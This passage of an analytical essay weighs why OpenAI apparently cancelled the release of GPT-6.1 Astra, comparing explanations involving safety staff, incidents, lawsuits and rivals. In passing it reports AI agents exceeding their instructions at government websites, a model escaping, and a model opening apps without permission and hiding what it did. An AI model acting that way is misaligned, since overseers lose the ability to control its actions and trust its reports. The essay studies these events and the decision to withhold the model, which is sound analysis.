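Any of several causes could have been enough to explain the cancellation. Suppose holding a model back costs the company 15, and releasing it carries a 10 percent chance of a failure that would cost 100. The expected loss from releasing it is 10, so the company releases it. If recent incidents persuade its leaders that the chance is 20 percent, they hold the model back. They do the same if lawsuits or a planned share offering double the cost of a failure, or if rivals slow down and the cost of waiting falls from 15 to 8. If safety staff gain authority, their estimate of 20 percent may replace the product team's 10 percent. The decision looks the same from outside in every case, so only the timing and details can help distinguish the explanations.

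| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff gained authority | OpenAI stopped a launch because of bad behavior, which its rules didn't allow for before 2025 | Nobody outside knows who decided; OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers within days |
| Incidents changed leaders' minds | The training pause came three days earlier, and the model failed on the same kind of behavior | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the Hugging Face break-in |
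| Lawsuits and a planned share offering made failure more expensive | Florida had sued in June; a scandal before an offering could be very costly | The suits were mostly about harm to ChatGPT's users; safety news was itself upsetting investors |
| Rivals were slowing too | Amodei had called for a slowdown and Altman had agreed | Anthropic's own pauses came two months later |

The idea that rivals were slowing fits the timing worst. By late September, Anthropic had promised to let in outside evaluators but hadn't yet delayed a model. OpenAI's customers were threatening to move to Anthropic, and Jackson expected competitors to take advantage of the gap. OpenAI may have hoped that others would follow its example, but it couldn't count on them to do so.

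The financial explanation is harder to judge. Reuters had reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing for a share offering that might value it at up to $1 trillion. A company in that position has much to lose if its model lies to customers, but also if it tells investors that its newest product is unsafe. Jackson saw signs that investors were already reacting badly to such talk. The lawsuits don't explain the cancellation well. Tech Policy Press reported that eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, after the cancellation, and that their complaints concerned matters such as encouraging delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. If OpenAI had feared those suits, it would have worried more about how its chatbot talks to teenagers than about whether a coding agent stays within its permissions.

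The incidents are the most likely explanation for OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's agents had gone beyond their instructions at government websites, and a model had escaped on September 20. GPT-6.1 Astra then did worse than its predecessor at staying within its permissions and admitting what it had done. Leaders had spent the weekend explaining such behavior to federal agencies, so they had good reason not to release a model that did more of it. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra despite the break-in at Hugging Face, so alarm alone was not enough to stop a release. The bad test results gave the company a specific reason to stop this one, and it had that reason only because someone ran the tests and reported the results plainly.

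Business reasons may also have helped. An agent that opens apps without permission and hides what it did is a poor product, so the sales staff may not have pushed hard for it. The case is therefore weaker evidence of how a lab would handle a model that customers would want but that could also help someone build a weapon.

The explanations lead to different expectations for the next model. If the incidents were decisive, OpenAI will become more willing to launch after a year without any, because the ethics staff interviewed in 2023 found that the power they gained in a crisis usually faded. If safety staff have gained lasting authority, OpenAI would still hold back a model with the same test results after such a year, even with a rival about to launch.
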